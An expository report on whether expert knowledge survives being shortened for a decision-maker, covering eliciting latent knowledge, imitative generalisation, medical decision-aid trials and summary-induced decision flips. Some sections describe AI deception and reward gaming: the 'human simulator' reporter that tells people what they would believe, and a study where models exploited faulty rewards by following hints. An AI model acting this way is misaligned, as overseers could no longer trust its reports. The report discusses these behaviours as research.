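An expert can give a recommendation instead of reasons, but the expert still has to judge the outcomes by the chooser's values, and those values apply to things the chooser has concepts for. An AI system might describe the world using entirely different concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a vault that protects a diamond.

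An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and machines. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The owner needs to know only whether the diamond is still there. The predictor's calculations must contain this information, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show after the tampering.

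To get that bit out, somebody has to translate the predictor's variables into the owner's. This is easy if the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space. The owner thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A simple program could search the points for the diamond and report which of the three applied.

It is harder if nothing in the predictor corresponds to a diamond. The predictor might work with atoms where the owner thinks of solid objects. Or it might forecast events over many years from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier mismatch, in which a person looking at the variables would not recognise them as concepts at all. They use the name *ontology identification* for the problem of finding the right translation. (An ontology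 here is the set of things in terms of which a model describes the world.)

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts the problem to clear cases. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake, the owner has lost it, however strange the variables the predictor uses. A less clear case is a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one at a time, over many years. An owner who knew every detail might still be unsure whether she had her diamond. No expert could give her the right yes-or-no answer, because her values don't yet determine what it is. She would first have to decide whether she cares about the stone's history or only its structure, and to decide that she would have to learn a good deal about what happened.

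Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note some reasons for optimism about how often concepts can be translated. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways before they learn any words, and researchers keep finding structures in neural networks that resemble human concepts. They also prove when a translation must exist between two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each observer's variables must account for every connection between the parts, so that someone who knew the variables could learn nothing more about one part from the other. Bob's variables are then guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever his are, if and only if Alice could also work hers out from either part alone.

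In the proof, any information that can be learned from either part alone is a connection between the parts. Bob's variables account for all the connections, so they must determine that information. Conversely, Alice's variable has to follow from whichever hidden variable Bob picks. He might pick either part itself, so her variable must follow from each part.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium passes this test, because every large region of the gas has the same temperature and the regions have nothing else in common. "The system is harmful" would fail if the only evidence were two checks that are each right 90 per cent of the time, since neither would settle the matter. If each part of the evidence contained a thousand independent results of that kind, either part would almost settle it, and Wentworth and Lorell show that a slightly weaker guarantee then holds. The presence of a diamond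 probably passes in ordinary conditions, because a scale under the pedestal or a jeweller's inspection would normally be enough on its own to confirm it. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide one, and many useful concepts don't meet its conditions.

If no translation exists, the chooser may still be able to learn the missing concept. Schut and colleagues tried this with four of the world's best chess players. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns behind its plans, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Then they gave the players positions in which each pattern mattered, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on further positions. The players found AlphaZero's choices more often than before, even though nobody had put the concepts into words.

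The result is evidence against the idea that humans can never learn a machine's concepts. But the sample was only four people, and they were the people most likely to succeed. The researchers relied on the champions' ability to generalise from examples, which a beginner would not have. So an expert may be able to learn what the machine has learned, while a non-expert who has to choose still depends on the expert's word.

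### Knowledge that is useful only in bulk

A chooser could also understand every sentence an expert has to tell her and still find a short extract useless. In 2020, Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, a way for people to use this kind of knowledge when a neural network holds it. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) uses photographs of dogs to explain a simplified version.

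Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network trained on them may learn to say "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is white, and will then fail on huskies that stand on grass. A person would never take the snow rule seriously. So instead of letting the network generalise, the developers search for a text *z* from which people could label the photographs themselves. The best text is

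$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{i}\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big]$$

where *P<sub>H</sub>*(*z*) is how plausible people find the text before they see any data, and *P<sub>H</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label *y<sub>i</sub>* for photograph *x<sub>i</sub>* if they take the text as true. The search needs far more of these judgements than people could make, so models learn to imitate them. Finally, people use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from the sample how to label the rest. The models only copy human judgements, on the same sort of material that they trained on. The step from snow to grass comes from people.

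An example with invented numbers shows how the search chooses between texts. Suppose people give "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a chance of 1 in 10 and the snow rule a chance of 1 in 10,000. If both texts lead to the right label equally often, the description of the dog scores higher because it is a thousand times more plausible. But descriptions of animals are vague. If readers of the description give the right label a probability of only 0.90, while readers of the snow rule give it 0.99, each photograph of a husky on snow raises the snow rule's score relative to the description's by a factor of 1.1. After 73 such photographs, the snow rule has the higher score. A bad rule can therefore beat a good one because it is easier to put into words, which is another form of Polanyi's difficulty.

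Barnes recognises this problem. People usually learn to recognise a breed faster from pictures than from a description, and it is even less clear what instructions could help someone predict how a protein folds. A text containing everything a vision model has learned would also be extremely long. In Christiano's fuller version, *z* might be a whole library, which no one would read in full. Other models would find the relevant passages for each question, or argue over what the library implies while a person judged. The chooser would see a few pages at a time, selected for her decision, and the library as a whole would have no short version.

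She also suggests that *z* could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person with only a text would have to work through an image pixel by pixel. With the annotated network, he could find that the parts for pointed ears and a fluffy coat were active and conclude that the picture showed a husky. But somebody must check the notes, because a note labelling the snow detector "husky" would work just as well on the original photographs.

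A long *z* is also hard to judge as a whole. If it makes a thousand independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. Claims in a real library support one another, so the true figure depends on how they fit together, which a reader who sees only a few at a time may not discover. Take the claims "the system uses the new format", "the filter reads the new format" and "the formats differ". Any two have a 1/4 probability of both being true, but all three cannot be true together. If the third claim is instead "the formats match", the probability is still 1/4 for each pair, and it is also 1/4 for all three. Someone who checked claims two at a time could not tell the consistent library from the inconsistent one.

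Christiano later became less hopeful about compression. He came to think that a *z* that matched a network's performance would have to look much like the network's own weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Christiano and colleagues add that understanding may take much more computing than prediction. For example, a program that explains why a protein folds in a certain way may take far more computing to train than one that only predicts the shape. Even if the search worked perfectly, the best *z* might not mention diamonds. People could then use it to predict the video but not to tell whether the diamond was safe.

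Researchers have not yet tested the full proposal. The closest experiment is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026), which compared two ways of improving a language model at a task. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to earn more reward, so whatever it learns is hard to read. Prompt optimisation leaves the weights alone and has another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, so whatever it learns is in plain English. The researchers used three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward by following the hint.

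The instructions usually described the trick openly, but in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some of what the weights contained may have been impossible to express well in words. Part of the gap came from a poor search for instructions, however, because the instructions improved when the program that wrote them could see examples of the other model's work. The text was also not always a reliable guide to behaviour. In a few cases, innocent-looking wording still produced a trick after another model had deleted the passage describing it. This tests only one part of Christiano's idea, because the readers were language models and nobody scored the texts for plausibility. A commenter who noticed the resemblance to imitative generalisation knew of no experiments on the proposal itself.

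*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a program that proposes hypotheses in words and tests them on data. One hypothesis was that pictures are easier to remember if they show faces in unexpected contexts. Predictions that used these hypotheses were 10 to 12 per cent better than those of language models with ordinary prompts. A few sentences can therefore express knowledge that a model did not already apply. Because the predictions were not compared with those of a network trained directly on the data, the result does not show how much knowledge the sentences left out.

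### Messages that nobody can check

If the possible acts are fixed and the chooser's values settle which outcomes are better, an expert can always shorten the advice to the name of one act. Advice can't be shortened only when one of these conditions fails. The owner whose diamond changes atom by atom has no settled preference for the expert to apply, and a board that must handle unforeseen cases alone needs a rule rather than a verdict. In most of the other cases, a short message exists, but the chooser can't tell whether it is true.

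The vault shows how this happens even when the question is simple. The developers could train a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions about them. They would reward it for correct answers in cases that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would answer all of these cases correctly. The *direct translator* uses the predictor's variables to determine whether the diamond is there. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the person, and the training data doesn't include those cases because nobody could label them.

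Harder training cases are only a partial solution. To create them, one person, the operator, could try to fool another, the observer, and then supply the true answer. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90. This catches a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that looks for all hundred weaknesses using only human concepts, which will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

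Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives what the system considers most probable. If the people who grade the answers make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, a system that does as well as possible in training will copy the mistakes. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that says what the graders would believe. This holds for any method that judges systems only by their behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another. The theorem shows that such methods can't guarantee honest answers, but not how often they would fail to produce them.

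Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so the checking problem remains even when the chooser has every concept she needs and the answer is a single word. Their theorem does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality and then have it act as though its evaluator were ideal. But the developers never see an ideal evaluator's verdicts, so they still have to trust the model to extend the pattern correctly.

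The release decision shows how this kind of doubt can make an answer worthless. If the board puts the risk of harm at 0.3, then without further information it holds and gets 0. If it were certain to get an honest and correct answer about whether the system is safe, consulting the reporter would be worth 7, because seven systems in ten are safe and releasing a safe one is worth 10. But if the reporter is equally likely to be honest or a human simulator, and people would find nothing wrong with the system either way, an answer of "safe" lowers the risk only to about 0.18. That is still above the one-in-six limit for release, so the board holds whatever the answer, and consulting the reporter is worth nothing. A longer answer would not help, since a simulator could supply convincing details too. Evidence that the reporter is honest would help. If it made the board 90 per cent confident of this,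 the same answer would be worth 5.5.

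## Do people given a short summary choose as informed people would?

If a few facts settle most choices, people who read a good short summary should choose much as they would if they knew everything the expert knows. If some expertise cannot be shortened, they should often choose differently. The most evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades testing *decision aids*, which are leaflets, videos or web tools that state the options, their likely results and the values at stake. In these trials, unlike in the studies of voting cues, researchers chose at random who received the information.

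### Decision aids against usual care

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the latest review of decision aids from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants, who faced 71 different decisions. People who received an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. In the 21 trials that measured it, they were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13).

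The reviewers have high confidence in the first two results but only moderate confidence in the third. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* explains that few of the trials reported the third result. Those trials included 9,377 people, fewer than one in ten of the total.

The meaning of the 1.75 depends heavily on how a trial measures a match with values. The psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues introduced one common method in 2001 for screening tests. Participants answer questions about the test, rate how good an idea it seems to them, and then have it or decline it. The researchers count a choice as informed if the person knew enough and acted in line with her attitude. In other trials, researchers ask patients how much they care about particular outcomes, such as avoiding surgery, and check whether the answers predict the treatment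 they choose.

With Marteau's method, the score can improve without anyone choosing differently. Suppose an aid changes nobody's choice, and 80 per cent of people act in line with their attitudes with or without it, but it raises the share who know enough from 40 to 70 per cent. If knowing enough is unrelated to acting in line with one's attitudes, the share counted as making an informed choice rises from 32 to 56 per cent, a ratio of 1.75.

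These figures are invented. Decision aids do change some choices. In the 2017 edition of the review, people who received an aid were about 12 per cent less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. But nobody can tell from the ratio alone how much of the improvement came from people choosing better rather than knowing more about choices they would have made anyway.

The trials also compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of a clinical guideline, a leaflet on another topic, or nothing. So the review shows that a good short summary is better than a vague one or none. It cannot show how close people with an aid came to the choices they would have made with the full evidence, because no comparison group learned that evidence.

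Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret, by which they mean a feeling that patients report in a questionnaire. So far in this report, the word has meant the utility lost by choosing on a short message. A patient who never learns that another treatment would have suited her better can lose a lot of utility without feeling any regret. The result is therefore good evidence that decision aids do not upset people, but weak evidence about whether they chose well.

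### Trials in which one option was better

Researchers can check choices more directly when one option is better for almost everybody. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth College, designed trials with such a choice to test their *drug facts box*, a one-page table of how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) takes most of its figures from reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose staff can spend a year on a single drug and whose reports typically run to hundreds of pages.

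Their example is Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add to an antidepressant that has only partly worked. The manufacturer's advertisement gave no figures for how well the drug worked. According to the box, patients on Abilify improved by 3 points more than patients on a placebo, on a 60-point scale. An extra 11 per cent had a clinically important response, while an extra 21 per cent developed severe restlessness that made it hard to keep still. A patient can weigh these figures without knowing how the drug acts on the brain.

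In 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box. In the first, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 109 of them also saw the boxes, while the other 122 saw the standard small print. Of the people who saw the boxes, 70 per cent recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Asked which drug they would choose, 68 per cent of the box group picked the better one, compared with 31 per cent of the small-print group. Given the size of the groups, the true gap in choices is probably between 25 and 49 percentage points.

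The second trial tested whether people understood how much two heart drugs would help. Of those given the boxes, 72 per cent correctly identified how far a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 per cent of those without them. Of those without the boxes, 65 per cent overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, participants in both trials were 35 to 70 years old and returned their answers by post. Their choices were hypothetical, and real patients might be influenced by the price or by their doctor.

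A later trial with 2,944 participants is even better evidence for the few-facts view, because the researchers varied only an explanation of a sentence or two. Some drugs win approval because they improve a measurement, such as cholesterol, that doctors expect to affect people's health. When the researchers explained this, 71 per cent chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one known only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59 per cent without the explanation. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34 to 53 per cent, though almost half still chose the new one. Schwartz and Woloshin disclosed that they had founded a company, Informulary, and owned shares in it, so an independent replication would be welcome.

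Someone with expertise still has to write the box. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, includes one for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It states that the two main trials, analysed together, showed no meaningful difference between the drug and a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. One trial had looked favourable by itself, so a reader who knew only that one would have been misled, and most readers could not have combined the two sets of results themselves.

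A summary can also include too much. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. In the first, people who received less information understood the cost and quality figures better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, more people chose a better hospital when only the most important measure was made easier to interpret.

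In the third experiment, Peters and colleagues changed only whether a higher number meant better or worse staffing. When they gave the number of nurses per 100 patients, so that higher was better, 73 per cent of people chose the best hospital. When they gave the number of patients per nurse, 60 per cent did. Each figure can be calculated from the other, so a perfect reasoner would have chosen the same hospital both times. The effects were strongest among people who were poor with numbers. However, the researchers counted the higher-quality hospital as the better choice, and a patient who has to pay the bill might reasonably prefer a cheaper one.

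More detail does not always help experts either. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett, in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, note that people can use only a few variables at once but often ask for more. They describe a study in which Slovic had professional handicappers predict the winners of horse races from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. On average, they became no more accurate after the first five pieces, but they became steadily more confident. A chooser's request for a longer briefing is therefore poor evidence that it would improve her choice.

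### Shorter prospectuses, same investments

An experiment in finance had a less encouraging result. American mutual funds must give investors a prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages, and two-thirds of investors don't read it before they buy. In 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, proposed letting funds send a summary of two to four pages instead, expecting that investors would make better-informed decisions.

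Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the proposal on 186 administrative and technical staff at Harvard. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. One group received the full prospectuses and another only the summaries. A third group received the summaries and could ask for the full prospectuses, but few did. The funds were real, and each participant later received about $100, which was 0.1 per cent of what one of their two portfolios was worth after a month or a year.

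The three groups chose funds with similar fees and past returns. The main difference was that people who received the summary spent less time choosing. By the standard of a decision-sufficient message, the summary looks like a success because its readers did as well as readers of the long version, although both sets of readers chose badly.

The mistake concerned sales charges. One stock fund offered two classes of shares. An investor who put $100,000 into Class A paid 3.75 per cent on entry plus 1.26 per cent a year. Class C had no entry charge but cost 2.01 per cent a year, plus 1 per cent if the investor sold within 12 months. Over one month, Class A cost about 3.9 per cent and Class C about 1.2 per cent, but over ten years Class A was cheaper. Participants with a one-month horizon still chose portfolios whose charges were on average 2 percentage points higher than necessary. Their choices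 would have made sense only if they expected those funds to outperform the cheapest ones by an implausible 24 percentage points a year.

The summary listed the charges, but readers had to combine them with their own selling date, and many didn't. One more sentence, such as "if you will sell within a year, choose shares with no entry charge", might have helped them more than the hundreds of pages that the regulator let funds remove. The experiment shows that a short document can include the right facts without helping people to use them. It does not refute the idea that a few facts are enough.

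There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The extra charges reduced a participant's pay by only about $2, so many may not have thought them worth avoiding. The researchers had to discard the data of 125 other people because of errors in the materials. Each remaining group had about 62 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points between two groups in the share who chose a given option. The menus also left out index funds, which are usually the cheapest option, so even a very good summary could not have led anyone to them.

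Beshears and colleagues mention an earlier study by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano, who showed people a much briefer summary that compared each fund with similar ones. The summary made people pay more attention to past performance, which is a poor guide to future returns. The participants only rated imaginary funds on a scale, but the study suggests that a summary can make people give the wrong fact more weight just by making it easy to see.

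### What people remember

Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed *fuzzy-trace theory* with Charles Brainerd. It may explain why some short messages change choices and others don't. According to the theory, people who read a figure form two memories of it. One is verbatim, such as "a 2 per cent risk of stroke", and soon fades. The other is the gist, or what the figure means to them, such as "this operation could do me serious harm", and lasts much longer. Reyna also thinks that adults prefer to decide by the gist even while they still remember the figure, and that they use the simplest gist that distinguishes the options, often only the difference between some and none.

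Part of Reyna's evidence comes from a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first. But most prefer the gamble when the same programmes are described by deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second. On Reyna's account, people given the first version compare saving some with perhaps saving none, while people given the second compare some deaths with perhaps no deaths. She and Brainerd tested this by removing the chance of "saving nobody" from the first version's gamble and the chance that "nobody dies" from the second's. Participants could still work out every probability, but the difference between the two versions largely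 disappeared.

Reyna's theory also casts doubt on knowledge tests. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation has a 2 per cent risk of stroke. A week later, one remembers the risk as 0 per cent and the other as 10 per cent. The first is closer to the right figure, but he has forgotten that there is any risk, which is probably the fact that matters most to his choice. The second could still choose well. To find out whether a summary has worked, an expert should therefore wait a few days and then ask readers both what the risk is and what it means for them.

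The advice to writers is to state what a figure means alongside the figure itself. Reyna and Britain Mills tried this in 2014 with 734 American adolescents. One group took an established course on sexual health, another took a version rewritten to stress the gist of each lesson, and a third took neither. The study measured 26 outcomes, including intentions, attitudes and self-reported behavior. The established course improved 12 of them and the rewritten one improved 17. The comparison is useful because both courses taught much the same facts, although most of the outcomes were self-reported.

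But the same figure can have a different gist for different people. In the example of the two companies, a risk of 25 per cent means "too dangerous" to the first board and "worth it" to the second, so an engineer who supplies the gist has to know which board she is writing for. Schwartz and Woloshin describe an advertisement that claimed the statin Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk over four years fell from 2.8 to 1.5 per cent. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers are likely to remember a large benefit from the first and a small one from the second. The expert's judgement of the reader's values therefore matters more under Reyna's advice than it would if the expert gave only numbers.

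### When the expert is an AI system

Unlike a leaflet, a language model can answer questions, so it can in principle fit its advice to the person. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this works for medical decisions in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, with options from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

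The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than people who used other sources.

Some participants left out symptoms that the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not include it in the answer. In the first kind of failure, the model relied on information from someone who didn't know which facts mattered, much as a patient may not know which question to ask a surgeon. The length of the answer was not the problem there, since "Call an ambulance" is about as short as advice can get. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants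 with simulated patients played by a language model, but these did not predict how real people would fail.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. A model that chose the right course of action more often and asked about missing symptoms before answering could produce quite different results. But better medical knowledge alone would not be enough, because the older models already recognised nearly all the conditions when given the full description.

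Even trained people can fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors knew enough to understand the model's answers, so they must have ignored or overruled many good ones, or not asked for them.

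Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measured this kind of loss in terms of the value of information. They reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, with and without an AI system's prediction. For each set of judgements, they estimated how well a perfectly rational person could do knowing only those judgements, and compared this with how well she could do with all the data, including the AI system's predictions and seven features of each video, such as whether a face flickered.

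The AI system's predictions held about 65 per cent of the available value. The judgements of people without help held about 15 per cent, and those of people who had seen the predictions held about 30 per cent. People who saw the predictions could have kept the full 65 per cent by copying them, so they lost more than half the value of a single number that was already in a form they could use. The board that doubted its engineers also disregarded good advice. The percentages depend on what Guo and colleagues included in the data, however, and a video may contain useful clues that none of their seven features captured.

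Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when the people alone were better than the AI system, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it. A non-expert choosing alone usually does worse than their adviser would.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether a better explanation would help. They had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, so that participants couldn't interpret them but one version of the system could. Without an explanation, advice from that version reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. With a standard explanation, which listed how much each fact had raised or lowered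 the estimate, the reduction was no larger, at 5.88 points. It rose to 6.94 points when the researchers also highlighted the facts that had given the system information people had missed.

The gain is small, and the researchers had designed the task so that the system would have information that people lacked. Still, it suggests that explanations help by telling people what they have overlooked. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* after watching 25 physicians think aloud about difficult sepsis cases. The physicians saw eight kinds of AI-generated information, including unusual features of a case and what other doctors had done. They found it most valuable when it supported the decision they were working on and added to what they already knew. The study examined how the physicians reasoned, so it doesn't show that any of them chose a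 better treatment.

### Comparing a short summary with long instruction

None of these trials compares people who read a short summary with people who learned the subject properly. Beshears and colleagues came closest, but having eight prospectuses doesn't mean an investor has learned what is in them. A direct test would randomly assign people facing the same real decision either to read a summary or to learn the subject properly, and compare their choices.

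A trial could enroll men who must decide whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Researchers would first ask each man how much he wants to avoid each possible outcome, such as early death or incontinence after surgery. One group would then read a one-page summary. A second group would spend several days with specialists who disagree about screening, and could question them until the men understood the evidence. A third group could receive only a recommendation based on the values each man had stated. The researchers would have to count every man in the group he was assigned to, even if he left the sessions early, because men who finish them may differ from those who don't.

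The trial would need to be larger than most of those above. If about half the men choose screening, it would need roughly 770 men in each group to estimate the difference between the groups to within 5 percentage points. Even if equal shares of both groups chose screening, that would not prove the page was good enough. The page could have led some men to accept a test they would have refused with more knowledge, and an equal number to refuse one they would have accepted.

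To find these men, the researchers could give the long course to some of those who read the page, then ask them to choose again. Each man who changed his mind would be a possible *decision flip*, a case in which the summary leads to a different choice from the full source. But people sometimes change their minds for no good reason, so the researchers should also ask other readers of the page to choose again after the same delay, without the course. If 12 per cent switch after the course and 7 per cent switch without it, the course probably accounts for about 5 percentage points. The researchers should also estimate how much each man would have lost by his first choice.

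Political scientists already know how to inform voters in depth. In 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters together for a weekend of balanced briefings, discussion and questions to experts. The organisers compared the participants' opinions with those of people who had stayed at home. Many participants changed their views, but the organisers did not send anyone a one-page summary, so nobody knows how many of the same people would have done so after five minutes of reading.

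Knowing which men changed their choices after the course would also help to decide between the four views. If few did, and they had little to lose, a few facts would be enough for the men's decision. If the men who received only a recommendation also chose as the trained men did, they would not have needed even the facts. If the men who changed their choices mostly had unusual values, that would suggest the page suited only the typical reader. And if many men of all kinds changed their choices, and this continued after the researchers had tried several differently written pages, that would be the best evidence yet that this expertise could not be shortened.

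## Do summaries written by language models preserve the decision?

Experts wrote the decision aids and drug facts boxes in those trials, usually with a lot of time and care. A language model can summarise a document in seconds, so people now use models to shorten documents that no expert would have had time to summarise. The usual test of such a summary is factual accuracy, which requires the source to support every sentence, but a summary can pass this test and still lead the reader to the wrong choice.

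Suppose the engineers' full report would lead the board to put the risk of harm at 0.30. According to the report, the safeguards stopped all 400 of the testers' attacks, but every attack was in English and most customers will use other languages. If a model's summary mentions only the stopped attacks, the board might put the risk at 0.05 and release the system. At the true risk, releasing is worth −8, which is 8 less than holding. A summary that also mentioned the languages but gave the wrong date for the tests would fail the accuracy test, yet the board would still choose correctly.

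Language models can be accurate and still leave things out. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model invented or distorted anything in 75 answers, but both omitted information that experts had included, and they omitted more than smaller models did. Counting errors can't show whether those omissions would have mattered to anyone's decision.

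The *decision flip rate* measures this more directly. It is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different choice from the full source:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a(c_i)\neq a(x_i)\big]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *N* source documents, *c<sub>i</sub>* is its summary, and *a* is the act someone chooses after reading the text. The bracket is 1 if the two acts differ and 0 if they match.

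A flip rate needs a baseline, because people who read the same document twice may choose differently the second time, so even a perfect summary could have a rate above zero. A low rate can also be misleading. If the full reports support releasing nine systems in ten, a summary that always consists of the word "release" has a flip rate of only 10 per cent, but it gives the wrong decision for every system that the board needs to stop.

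### Company reports in twenty points

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured flip rates for investment decisions. Their documents were 300 quarterly filings from large American companies, limited to the section where managers explain the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where managers discuss the results with analysts. Language models cut each document to 20 bullet points, about 4 per cent of its length.

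Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, stood in for the investor. They read either the source or the summary and gave the probability that the evidence pointed to a return below −5 per cent in the next quarter (bear), above +5 per cent (bull), or in between (neutral). The researchers averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most probable label as the decision.

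These judges changed their decision 7.0 per cent of the time when they read the same filing again, and 31.5 per cent of the time when they read a plain summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead. The summary itself therefore seems to have changed the decision for roughly one filing in four. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed under several ways of shortening the documents.

| Text given to the judges | Filings | Earnings calls |
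|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Plain summary | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| Summaries by two models, merged into one | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Summary written to keep the context | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| The better of two such summaries, after checks against the source | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Source with low-information words deleted | 43.0 to 49.8 | 40.8 to 59.7 |

An earnings call by Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, shows how a summary can flip a decision. Managers described Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, as an opportunity whose value they could not yet estimate. They also warned that they could not rule out further problems with older programmes. One summary left out the warning and called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside". A judge chose neutral after reading the full transcript but bull after reading this summary.

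To find out whether this was a pattern, Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into individual facts and sort them into headline results, context and boilerplate. Context included comparisons, caveats and anything else that affected how to interpret a headline result. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but 9 per cent of those in the plain summaries.

When the researchers added the missing context to the summaries of filings whose decisions had flipped, 37 per cent returned to the original decision, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Part of this difference comes from the method, because they had told the model that sorted the facts to look for those whose removal would change how the judge interpreted a headline. Lost context also can't be the whole explanation, since nearly two-thirds of the flips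 remained after the researchers restored it. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter and lost less context. Restoring the context reversed 33 per cent of those flips, compared with 19 to 27 per cent for the other facts.

Another cause may be that each model has its own slant. Lee and colleagues compared four summarising models and found that summaries from some pushed the judges towards bullish decisions, while summaries from others pushed them towards bearish ones. On average, summaries by two different models led to different decisions for about one document in four. In a smaller test with longer summaries, of up to 40 bullet points, decisions still flipped much more often than when the judges reread the source.

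Changing the instructions helped more. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to keep the context that gave each point its meaning, flips on the filings fell from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent. But the new instructions also told the model that a reader would use the summary to choose between bear, neutral and bull, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The INDEX problem suggests that telling the model what the decision is should help a lot, because an expert who knows the chooser's question can leave out almost everything else.

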